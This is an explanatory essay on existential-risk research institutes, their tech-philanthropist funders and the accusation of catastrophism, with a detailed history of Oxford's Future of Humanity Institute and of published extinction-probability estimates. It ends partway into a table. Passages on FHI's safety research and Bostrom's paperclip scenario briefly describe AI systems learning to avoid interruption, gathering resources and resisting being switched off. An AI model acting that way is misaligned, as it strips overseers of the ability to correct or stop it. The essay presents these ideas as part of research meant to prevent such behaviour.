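# Existential-risk research institutes, their philanthropic funders, and the charge that they promote catastrophism

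## The institutes, their funders and the charge against them

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently damage humanity's prospects. These include asteroid strikes, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and, increasingly since about 2010, advanced artificial intelligence. A few small institutes in Britain and the United States brought the study of these risks together into one field, relying heavily on donations from people who had made fortunes in technology. Critics accuse the institutes and their donors of promoting catastrophism. They say researchers exaggerate remote dangers and frighten the public, and that the fear brings in money and excuses extreme policies. Defenders reply that hardly anyone else was studying the worst things that could happen, and that the work has found practical ways to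 make them less likely.

### What the terms mean

In 2002 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Cremer and Kemp, *Democratising Risk*, 2021). Much of the field still uses this wording. Loss of potential is harder to define than extinction, and in 2013 Bostrom described four ways it could happen. Humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, which he defined as the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are as high as is feasible. It could also collapse or stagnate and never reach that stage, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects.

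The strange result is that a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years, without much new technology, would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died in a nuclear war. This criticism comes from colleagues. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart, and they doubt that many people outside the field would see the two outcomes as equivalent. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential risk more loosely, as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

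Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering anything that could do serious harm on a planetary scale. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* treats existential risk as an especially severe kind that rules out recovery. Under some definitions, the Second World War counts as a global catastrophe because it did enormous damage, even though humanity's long-run development continued. This example is from *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes of an interview with the head of a think tank on such risks. Usage is loose, however. Baum (2015) explained to an online forum that his own institute uses "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others mean by existential risk. Readers who see a probability of "global catastrophe"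 therefore need to find out which kind the author means, because a figure that is believable for a disaster on the scale of a world war may be absurd for one that leaves no survivors.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists give to global health and take no special interest in the far future, but the two ideas fit together easily through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain. If future people count as much as living ones, and there could be enormously many of them, then spending that reduces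 the chance of extinction by even a tiny amount has a higher expected value than almost any other use of the same money.

### Five institutes

The oldest of the institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded, by its own account, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who were also its first backers. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, which researchers now call alignment. It took its current name in 2013 and is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, independent of any university. Its staff now tell the public that human extinction is the default outcome of the present course, and that the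 only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Critics who talk about catastrophism often mean statements like these.

Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started, since academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these. Its first funding came from James Martin, a writer on technology, through the Oxford school named after him. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to its farewell page.

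The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has always been tiny. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, and its work still reflects that background, leaning towards quantitative risk assessment and policy. It is not part of a university. GCRI says it operates as a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. No single founding donor stands out. In 2015 Baum was the only full-time employee, and he said GCRI had a small base of funding and no office. Larger sums came later. By June 2022 it had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*.

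The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge grew out of a taxi ride. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls sharing a cab in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Huw Price, who held a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, and Tallinn founded the centre in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had already published a book on the dangers of the century. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* acknowledges that Tallinn paid to start the centre. A CSER update reports that the next two sponsors were also private individuals, one of them a member of an effective altruist careers organisation, and that the European Research Council ranked the centre's grant application highly but turned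 it down. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. The centre's staff work on biological and environmental risks as well as AI, and they helped to organise workshops at the Vatican that, according to CSER's *About us*, fed into the papal encyclical on climate change.

Unlike the other institutes, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does more grant-making and campaigning than research. It launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014 but is an independent charity, and volunteers ran it at first. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. FLI's *Our history* lists grant programmes, conferences, short films about autonomous weapons and open letters, including the March 2023 letter calling for a pause on training AI systems larger than GPT-4. By late 2026 the slogan on its homepage was "Fighting for a human future."

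The institutes are two university research groups, one very small think tank and two bodies that now put much of their effort into persuading the public. Alarmism at one is therefore weak evidence of alarmism at the others. The institutes also had little money for a long time. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in its early years, it found that the largest groups were FHI and MIRI, each with a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

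### The donors

James Martin, the first of these funders, believed that the present century would make or break civilisation. He took a personal interest in FHI and argued its case when he visited Oxford. His later donations went to the wider school, to which he pledged another $50 million in 2009 if other donors would match it, and they did, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

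Tallinn's name appears more often than anyone else's. He founded CSER, gave it seed funding, and sits on FLI's board. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave FLI $10 million in 2015 for AI safety research, according to the EA Forum's *Elon Musk*. The money paid for FLI's first grant programme. Musk has also given to FHI and has sat on CSER's advisory board. In the same years he co-founded OpenAI, one of the companies whose products the alarm concerns.

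The gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was almost accidental. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent him half of their supply to promote it, and in 2021 its value on paper rose above $1 billion. He expected a crash and hurried to give the coins away, including a large block to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, FLI turned its share into about $500 million, far more than he had thought possible. FLI describes the donation as unconditional and says that it works partly as an endowment, which helps to guarantee its independence. In 2025 FLI did little fundraising and covered the gap between income and spending from these reserves. This gives it less reason to frighten people into donating, but also fewer people to answer to. Buterin has since said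 publicly that he disagrees with its turn to politics.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have become the field's steadiest source of money. They give through a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and Coefficient Giving since then, which has funded FHI and many newer groups. Cremer and Kemp point out that Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run it, held a view of the future very close to the one in Bostrom's papers. This is hardly a scandal, since people fund what they believe in, but it means that researchers and funders started from many of the same assumptions.

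### Where the word "catastrophism" comes from

The word "catastrophism" comes from geology. In the early nineteenth century the French naturalist Georges Cuvier and his followers held that sudden, violent events such as great floods had shaped the Earth. Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) explained the same rocks by slow processes that are still at work. The English scholar William Whewell named Lyell's view uniformitarianism and contrasted it with catastrophism. Lyell's view prevailed for a long time, and "catastrophist" came to suggest someone who blames a disaster when a more patient explanation would do. That was a little unfair, since geologists now accept that some catastrophes did happen and treat them as extreme cases of natural processes.

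Political writers then borrowed the term. In 2012 Sasha Lilley, David McNally, Eddie Yuen and James Davis published *Catastrophism*, a book of essays about doomsday talk on the left, on the right and among environmentalists. Sandronsky, in a review also titled *Catastrophism*, defines the word as the view that society is heading for ecological, economic and moral collapse, and adds that some who hold this view expect the collapse to bring cleansing and rebirth. The four writers accepted that climate change is real and grave, but they wanted activists to give up doomsaying. According to the Publishers Weekly notice of *Catastrophism*, Yuen argued that constant talk of apocalypse had made the idea banal and that awareness of climate change had led to apathy rather than action.

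In the dispute over existential-risk institutes, catastrophism has the narrower meaning of treating catastrophe as likelier or nearer than the evidence supports, and using fear of it to win attention, money or power. This meaning leaves out the hope of rebirth, and nobody at these institutes looks forward to collapse. Baum likes to tell audiences, in an image from one of James Martin's books, that civilisation is passing through rapids and has a beautiful future ahead if it gets through. In that picture, collapse would deprive people of that future.

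### Five claims inside one charge

Critics who accuse the institutes of promoting catastrophism usually combine several claims. Each could be true while the others are false, and different evidence is relevant to each.

One criticism is that researchers put the probability of catastrophe too high. This is hard to check because there are no past human extinctions to count. Rees once gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the next century. Baum told GiveWell in 2013 that the total probability of a global catastrophe over the following decade or two depended on many poorly understood details, and that he knew of no credible estimate of it. This is a damaging admission from an insider, but it doesn't prove the critics right, since a poorly supported estimate may be too low as easily as too high.

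If losing the future is almost infinitely bad, nearly any measure against it can look justified. Even someone who got every probability right could multiply them by a value so large that mass surveillance seemed worthwhile. Measures taken against a feared catastrophe can do more harm than good, a danger called response risk, and Cremer and Kemp think the most influential work in their field is especially open to misuse of this kind.

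Critics say that donors manufactured the concern by paying for posts, conferences and institutes until a private worry looked like an academic consensus. The researchers call much of this activity field-building. Sandberg, who spent most of FHI's life there, describes it as convincing other practitioners that a topic is worthy of study, showing that progress is possible, setting up organisations and helping to direct funding and interest to the field. A hostile critic could describe it in almost the same words. Whether this builds a field or manufactures one depends on whether the problem is real and whether independent people, with no grant at stake, come to the same view. It also matters what the researchers would have done without the donors. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years, when money was short, they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills, so ordinary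 academic funding also skewed the research.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Saying that AI could end the world makes it sound impressive, and rules against such powerful systems may burden small rivals more than the leading AI companies and their investors. Musk is an obvious example, since he has donated to AI safety and founded an AI company. MIRI's demand for a complete halt is harder to explain this way, because it is hard to see how a company would profit from being shut down. But a company can gain from the alarm even if the halt is never adopted.

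The last complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, who studied the social side of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, wrote that speculation about general AI "diverts our attention from more pressing social and ethical issues" that today's specialised systems raise. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who quote them, agree that too strong a focus on one kind of risk can make researchers overlook others, but deny that attention to different risks has to be zero-sum. Whether it is zero-sum in practice depends on where money, headlines and lawmakers' time have gone.

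The people who make these claims agree on little else. Technology optimists, many of them founders and investors, fear that alarm will prevent inventions that would save lives, and they object most to the probabilities and the drastic measures. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by automated systems, tend to focus on the crowding-out and the commercial motive. The two groups' complaints conflict, since the optimists think the alarm will cripple AI companies and the ethicists think it helps them. Buterin, who fits neither camp, funded the work and now worries that political campaigns with "big money pools" can end in authoritarian and fragile solutions.

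Criticism also comes from scholars inside the field. Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes vital but object to the "techno-utopian approach", their name for a mixture of transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond the human condition), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it) and strong longtermism (the view that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the long-run future). They consider this position fringe among the world's population and unsafe as the basis for a whole field. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of how bad that would be, and they want the public to have a say in what the field recommends.

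## What the Future of Humanity Institute did in nineteen years

FHI is a good test of the charge of catastrophism because it was the best known of the five institutes and its members wrote a great deal about their work. Their papers and projects describe that work as solving problems, whereas the charge would lead us to expect work aimed mainly at frightening people.

Most of the evidence comes from two sympathetic writers. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns in the preamble to his final report that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough is an outsider, but he is fond of the institute. He gives it a chapter in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a book about people who try to prevent large disasters, and Bostrom has put the chapter on his own website.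 Both men also report things that do not flatter the institute, and these deserve more trust than the praise because neither man had a reason to invent them.

### How the researchers chose their work

In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called its research agenda "opportunistic". He wanted his staff to pick questions they could analyse and, among those, the ones where a new insight would help humanity most. Sandberg compares the routine that followed to raising seedlings in a greenhouse. Somebody would notice a neglected topic, and a few people would work on it, sheltered from ordinary academic pressures, until they knew whether they could make progress. If they could, they built a field around it through workshops, research agendas and new recruits. Once the field could survive without them, they moved on to another topic.

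FHI's work on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI, began with a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman of a race between teams building a powerful AI. In the model, safety work slows a team down and the first to finish takes the whole prize, so each team has a reason to skimp on safety even if all of them would prefer a careful race. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a Governance of AI Program, and he published his research agenda for the subject in 2018. His team became the largest at FHI. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions.

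FHI's researchers also gave up some subjects. Their first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human abilities, in which the Oxford group covered memory and thinking. One lasting product of that period is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006. If someone objects to a drug that would make people cleverer, the test is to ask whether it would be good to make people slightly less clever. If they object to that too, they must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and they owe a reason for thinking so. Without one, they are probably just attached to the way things are. By about 2010 the academic debate had settled into a few fixed positions and the subject looked minor beside AI and global catastrophes, so most of the staff dropped it.

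Ranking topics by how much is at stake pulls researchers towards studying disaster, because extinction will come near the top of every list, above subjects such as the ethics of memory drugs. FHI's agenda grew darker over time without anyone there needing to exaggerate. An outsider who saw only the list of topics could easily mistake it for a fixation on doom.

### What they produced

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, but it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books, with 32 more papers in preparation. If those four people wrote everything themselves, each finished about one article or chapter a month. That rate is evidence of hard work but weak evidence that the research was useful, since some of it was probably the bill-paying research that Sandberg recalls.

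Some of FHI's most practical research had nothing to do with extinction. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so a flaw in one model could hurt many companies at once. Amlin, a reinsurance company, brought this concern to FHI. The researchers studied how such errors arise and spread, and by 2015 they had produced a system for scoring this kind of risk. Sandberg thinks the research was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it to another Oxford institute.

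Sandberg also reprints the mission statements from FHI's website. In 2005 the aim was to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2008 it had narrowed to bringing excellent scholarship to big-picture questions. The 2016 version required a research question to be critically important for humanity's future, unduly neglected, and open to some answer or at least a useful new insight. From 2017 the institute "explores what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". None of the statements contains the words "risk", "catastrophe" or "extinction". That counts a little against the charge of catastrophism, though a mission statement shows only what an organisation's staff would like outsiders to think. The shift from understanding the future to ensuring a good one is more telling, because FHI's researchers became more interested in changing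 things, which gave them more reason to persuade.

#### AI safety, and a claim that shrinks

Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew too long to remain a chapter. FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, meaning the engineering and mathematics of building AI systems that do what people intend. They and their colleagues worked on ways to isolate a powerful system, to make it indifferent to certain facts about the world so that it has no motive to interfere with them, and to design systems that people can interrupt. Making a system interruptible is difficult because an agent that earns its reward by finishing a task may learn to avoid whatever stops it. Others at FHI studied how a machine could infer human values from people's behavior, and how a human overseer could step in while a system is still learning.

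In 2019 FHI also published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report that criticized the institute's most famous scenario, in which advanced AI is a single agent with goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had joined FHI in 2011, argued in the report that many situations don't require such an agent and that companies are more likely to build large collections of AI services. People could then have many of the benefits of superintelligence without some of the dangers. FHI's decision to publish the report counts against the charge that the institute was devoted to spreading fear.

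Ough makes the biggest claim for FHI's usefulness. He writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, "after a period at FHI", helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Ough says that every major language model now depends on this method. But his wording puts the invention after the two men's time at the institute, so it doesn't show that FHI invented a remedy now in daily use all over the world. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier and shorter version of his account, names only Leike. Sandberg had every reason to claim the method for FHI, but he only lists two 2017 papers on learning with a human in the loop. FHI can fairly say that it gave early work and company to someone who later helped to build an important tool.

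The link to FHI is stronger for a benchmark of AI truthfulness that Owain Evans made with two of the institute's research scholars. It measures how often language models repeat common falsehoods, and according to Ough major developers still use it. He also writes that dozens of former staff now work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. He names only some of them, so the number is best taken as a well-informed reporter's impression. The jobs they took are also weak evidence of what they achieved in them.

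#### Biology and the pandemic

FHI's work on biological risk was mostly about prevention. Its researchers argued for better ways of tracing an engineered germ to the laboratory that made it, and two of them compiled a list of dangerous pathogens that had escaped from laboratories between 1975 and 2016. They also studied information hazards, which are facts that do harm when they spread. For example, a detailed public warning about a new weapon may teach somebody how to make it. This gives people who study biological risk a reason to say less in public, whereas catastrophists would be expected to say more.

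In December 2017 Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented FHI, as a non-governmental organisation, at a Geneva meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Sandberg does not mention any resulting change to the treaty or its enforcement, so the visit is evidence that FHI's people attended a meeting where decisions were made, but not that they influenced those decisions.

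In early 2020 FHI's biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus and told colleagues to get ready to work from home. Ough regards this as a vindication of sorts, which is generous, because the outbreak was already public and plenty of epidemiologists were worried too. FHI's later work on the pandemic is more impressive. Its researchers set up a forecasting project that gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. A study led by Jan Brauner estimated how much different government measures, such as closing schools, had slowed the virus. Sandberg says that it became one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of the journal *Science*. That is hard to believe of a paper that was then three years old, at least if he means ordinary academic citations.

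Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, wanted to warn the whole world about a second wave some months ahead. He had an offer of philanthropic money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the larger project never happened. Kulveit told Ough that he came to worry that the same mismatch of speeds would apply to other risks FHI studied. Neither Ough nor Sandberg reports how accurate the first forecasts were. Still, the forecasting was an attempt to reduce a disaster as it unfolded.

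FHI's last major book, Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, was more cheerful. It came out in 2024, just as the institute was closing, and is about how people could find meaning in a world where technology had solved their practical problems. Some readers took it as a sign that he had become more hopeful, but he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. He said the dangers had seemed more urgent to describe in 2014, and now it seemed time to describe the good outcomes too.

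### Sorting the research

A rough count helps to check whether these examples are typical. The research part of Sandberg's final report has sixteen headings, including sub-headings. Each can be classed by whether most of the work under it aimed mainly to convince people that a danger is real or large, to improve how people reason about the future or decide what matters in it, or to reduce a danger.

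| What most of the work was for | Headings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Existential Risk | 1 |
| Methods | Macrostrategy; Longtermism; Effective Altruism; Applied Epistemology, Rationality and Decision-theory; Ethics | 5 |
| Remedies | Biological Risk; AI Risk and Alignment; AI governance | 3 |
| None of these | Grand Futures; Extraterrestrial Intelligence; Technology; Whole Brain Emulation; Digital Minds; Human Enhancement Ethics; Deep Utopia | 7 |

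The largest group would surprise a reader who knew FHI only from the newspapers, because the institute's staff spent so much time on galaxies and aliens. Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a brain into software, and the work on digital minds is about whether AI systems could matter morally. In Grand Futures, Sandberg tries to work out the physical limits on what a civilisation spread across space could do. Macrostrategy, in the group above, is the study of how today's actions affect the very long term.

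The sorting depends on judgement. AI risk and biology are listed as remedies, but much of the writing on AI risk and some of the writing on biology argued that the danger exists. Moving both headings to the first row gives three warnings and one remedy. A critic and a defender could therefore each draw up an honest table that suited them, though warnings are a minority in either version.

The list of 61 key papers on the Future of Humanity Institute's closing web page gives a similar picture. The papers are grouped by field. AI safety, AI governance and biological risk together have 21, about a third, and existential and catastrophic risk has 15, about a quarter. Not all of those 15 are warnings. One, by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, is called "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?", another puts an upper limit on how often natural hazards could wipe out humanity, and a third is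 about refuges that might help people recover.

Neither count can settle the matter. FHI's own people chose the headings and the papers, and probably chose ones they were proud of. A paper proposing a remedy counts the same whether or not anyone adopted it. Most importantly, every heading counts as one, however many people heard about the work. Outside the field, far more people have heard of Bostrom's paperclips than have read a technical report on interruptible machines.

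### *Superintelligence* and the headlines

The paperclips come from a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003, before FHI existed. A powerful AI is told to increase a paperclip factory's output. It improves itself and eventually turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody in the story, including the machine, is malicious. The story rests on two ideas that Bostrom and Armstrong later set out more formally. The first is that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decency. The second is that many different goals give a system the same reasons to do dangerous things, such as gathering resources and resisting being switched off.

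Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this argument to a mass audience and became a *New York Times* bestseller. It opens with another fable, in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help build their nests. One fretful sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first. The others ignore him, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on future technologies.

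This is the strongest evidence against FHI. A good fable conveys a conclusion and the feeling that goes with it, but not how likely the story is. Bostrom also made careful arguments, but the owl fable spread more widely. Ough partly credits the book's success to Bostrom's gift for storytelling, and raises the possibility that men like Altman might have been slower to see the power of such machines if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, FHI's best-known warning may have made some people keener to build the machines it warned about.

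Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Ough that the paperclip scenario now looks out of date, because AI seems to be developing as many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over. He thought it a little harsh to call the forecast a mistake, since no meaningful AI existed when Bostrom made it. He said FHI's people had backed up their fame with serious research, unlike well-known commentators such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who have written about humanity's fate without becoming experts in it.

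Newspapers sensationalised some of the institute's work, and Sandberg collects examples in a footnote, which he finds amusing. One newspaper reported "Human extinction fears" after an Oxford "boffin" had spoken about AI, and another invoked Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. *The Sun* told its readers that robotic aliens were hibernating and preparing for a dramatic return. That story came from a paper about information and physics by Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, which argued that an advanced civilisation might do best to wait a very long time before using its resources, since computing becomes more efficient as the universe cools. The paper described no threat to anyone.

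The headlines about AI are different because the underlying claim was FHI's. Editors may have added the references to Skynet and boffins, but Bostrom and his colleagues did think that AI could cause human extinction. They also liked publicity. Sandberg was a regular voice on British radio and television, and FHI's staff regarded outreach as part of the job. He says they often worried about too much media attention, which took up time and led to misunderstandings, but he gives no example of anyone at FHI asking a newspaper to tone a story down.

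By the time the institute closed, its public reputation rested on fear of AI. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* said FHI and Bostrom had "taught the world to fear existential AI risks". The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), a review of Ough's book, calls Bostrom a godfather of the AI doomers, and the reviewer suspects that the whole movement is "just another millennarian apocalypse cult". The reviewer prefers the chapters on asteroids, solar storms and volcanoes, and considers those risks far more dangerous. But they were part of the same field. FHI's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered asteroid impacts, and Sandberg appears in Ough's chapter on super-eruptions. The reviewer objects to the concern about AI in particular, and to the habit of putting probabilities on that risk.

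Carla Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk* and knows FHI from the inside, goes further than the journalists. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all dangers, rather than treating AI, biology and climate as separate categories. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes outbreaks of animal disease more frequent while people in the risk community work on better protective masks. He writes that FHI's usual reply was that studying underlying causes is reasonable but unlikely to give a small institute quick results. That may be true, but it is also convenient for researchers who would rather not confront the meat industry.

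Sandberg's own list of FHI's failures is nearly all about management. He writes that its leaders put too little effort into university politics, misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take what they said, and kept an informal structure after the group had outgrown it. The list does not include overstating a danger. A more personal comment of his, which a reader posted beneath the report on an online forum, comes closer to the critics' complaint. In it he wrote that if FHI failed intellectually, it was probably by developing a shared model of the world that needed more constant challenge. He hoped there would be more institutes like FHI that did not think alike.

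FHI's hiring may have made this worse by deterring the people best able to tell a director that he is wrong. Bostrom gave people contracts of two or three years and renewed only about three in ten. Sandberg approves, because it kept those who loved the work and let the careerists go. Richard Chappell, a philosopher on the same forum, pointed out that it would also put off established academics, especially those with families, who would never leave a permanent post for a temporary one.

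Ough's defence of FHI is modest. He thinks that without it the world would still have developed AI governance and asked whether machines can feel, but later and with fewer trained people. This can't be tested, but it is much easier to believe than the idea that one small office in Oxford either saved the world or terrified it. When Ough asked Bostrom whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

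### Why Oxford closed it

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Staff gradually left, and much of the grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

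Former FHI staff blame bureaucracy for its closure. In a statement published in the Oxford Times, Bostrom described a growing "pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy". Staff invented a unit of effort, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, says that is how many it took him to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had shut the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

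Others who worked there assign the blame differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before he helped to set up its Cambridge counterpart, wrote on the forum that the breakdown was not one-sided, and that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. Some of the quarrels were minor. The faculty criticised staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments, and it once paid the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel.

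A deeper problem was that the faculty and FHI valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that Oxford philosophers valued papers that appeared in prestigious journals and were cited by other scholars, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and the faculty was running an institute larger than itself whose work it did not especially admire.

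The most damaging episode began in January 2023, after the freeze, when Bostrom published an email he had sent to an online group in 1996. He had learned that Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, was likely to publish it first. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in describing how others would hear the remark. He called the email disgusting and apologised. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

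Some critics connect the email with the closure. Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggests that Oxford was trying to distance itself from its long association with this kind of thinking. Torres, quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, had long attacked the ideas behind FHI on similar grounds. The email was probably not the main cause, because the freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was talking about it, but it may have made the institute harder to rescue. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the decision and was told that it did not, and that Oxford lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

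No one who has spoken about the closure mentions alarmism. There is little evidence from the faculty or the university, because Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined to talk to Ough, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement. A faculty embarrassed by talk of human extinction might keep quiet about it, but a spokesperson told Cherwell that FHI had made "an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on closely related questions under the same faculty in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing.

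## How the chance of catastrophe is estimated, and whether the estimates run high

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the published probabilities of extinction caused by AI are personal judgements expressed as numbers, and too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can also estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with house fires, or by calculating from a well-tested theory. But extinction caused by AI has no similar past events, and nobody has a theory of advanced AI good enough to calculate with. Most of the well-known figures for other man-made dangers are personal judgements too, so it matters a great deal whom the researchers asked and how they worded the questions.

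### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008, FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks and gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from all causes. Participants thought the most likely causes were superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, with a median of 5% each. The medians were 4% for all wars combined, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural pandemic.

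Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at a conference on catastrophes, who probably take catastrophes more seriously than most people do. They don't say how many answered. They left out blank answers, although a blank may have meant zero, and leaving out zeros raises the median. They also warned of unpacking bias, people's tendency to give an event a higher probability after it has been split into separate causes. Their respondents had estimated the risk from eight kinds of disaster as well as the total. They told readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

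Few who repeated the number passed on the warning. A 2023 press article, Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, gave what looks like the same figure, "nearly 1 in 5", as FHI's own estimate of existential risk this century. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on an effective altruist forum, reports that its writer had been quoting a chance of about 10%, or 5 to 19%, based on four sources: the survey, a Vox article that cited it, the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and a report that cited both the survey and the Stern Review. The Stern Review had not estimated the risk of extinction either. Its economists assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would come to an end, because they needed a reason to value the future slightly less than the present. Over a century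 that compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The four sources therefore rest on one questionnaire and one assumption in an economic formula.

### Ord's one in six

The most quoted estimate is in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Ord worked at FHI, and the figure is his own judgement after years of study. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse or a tyranny from which people never recover.

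| Danger | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
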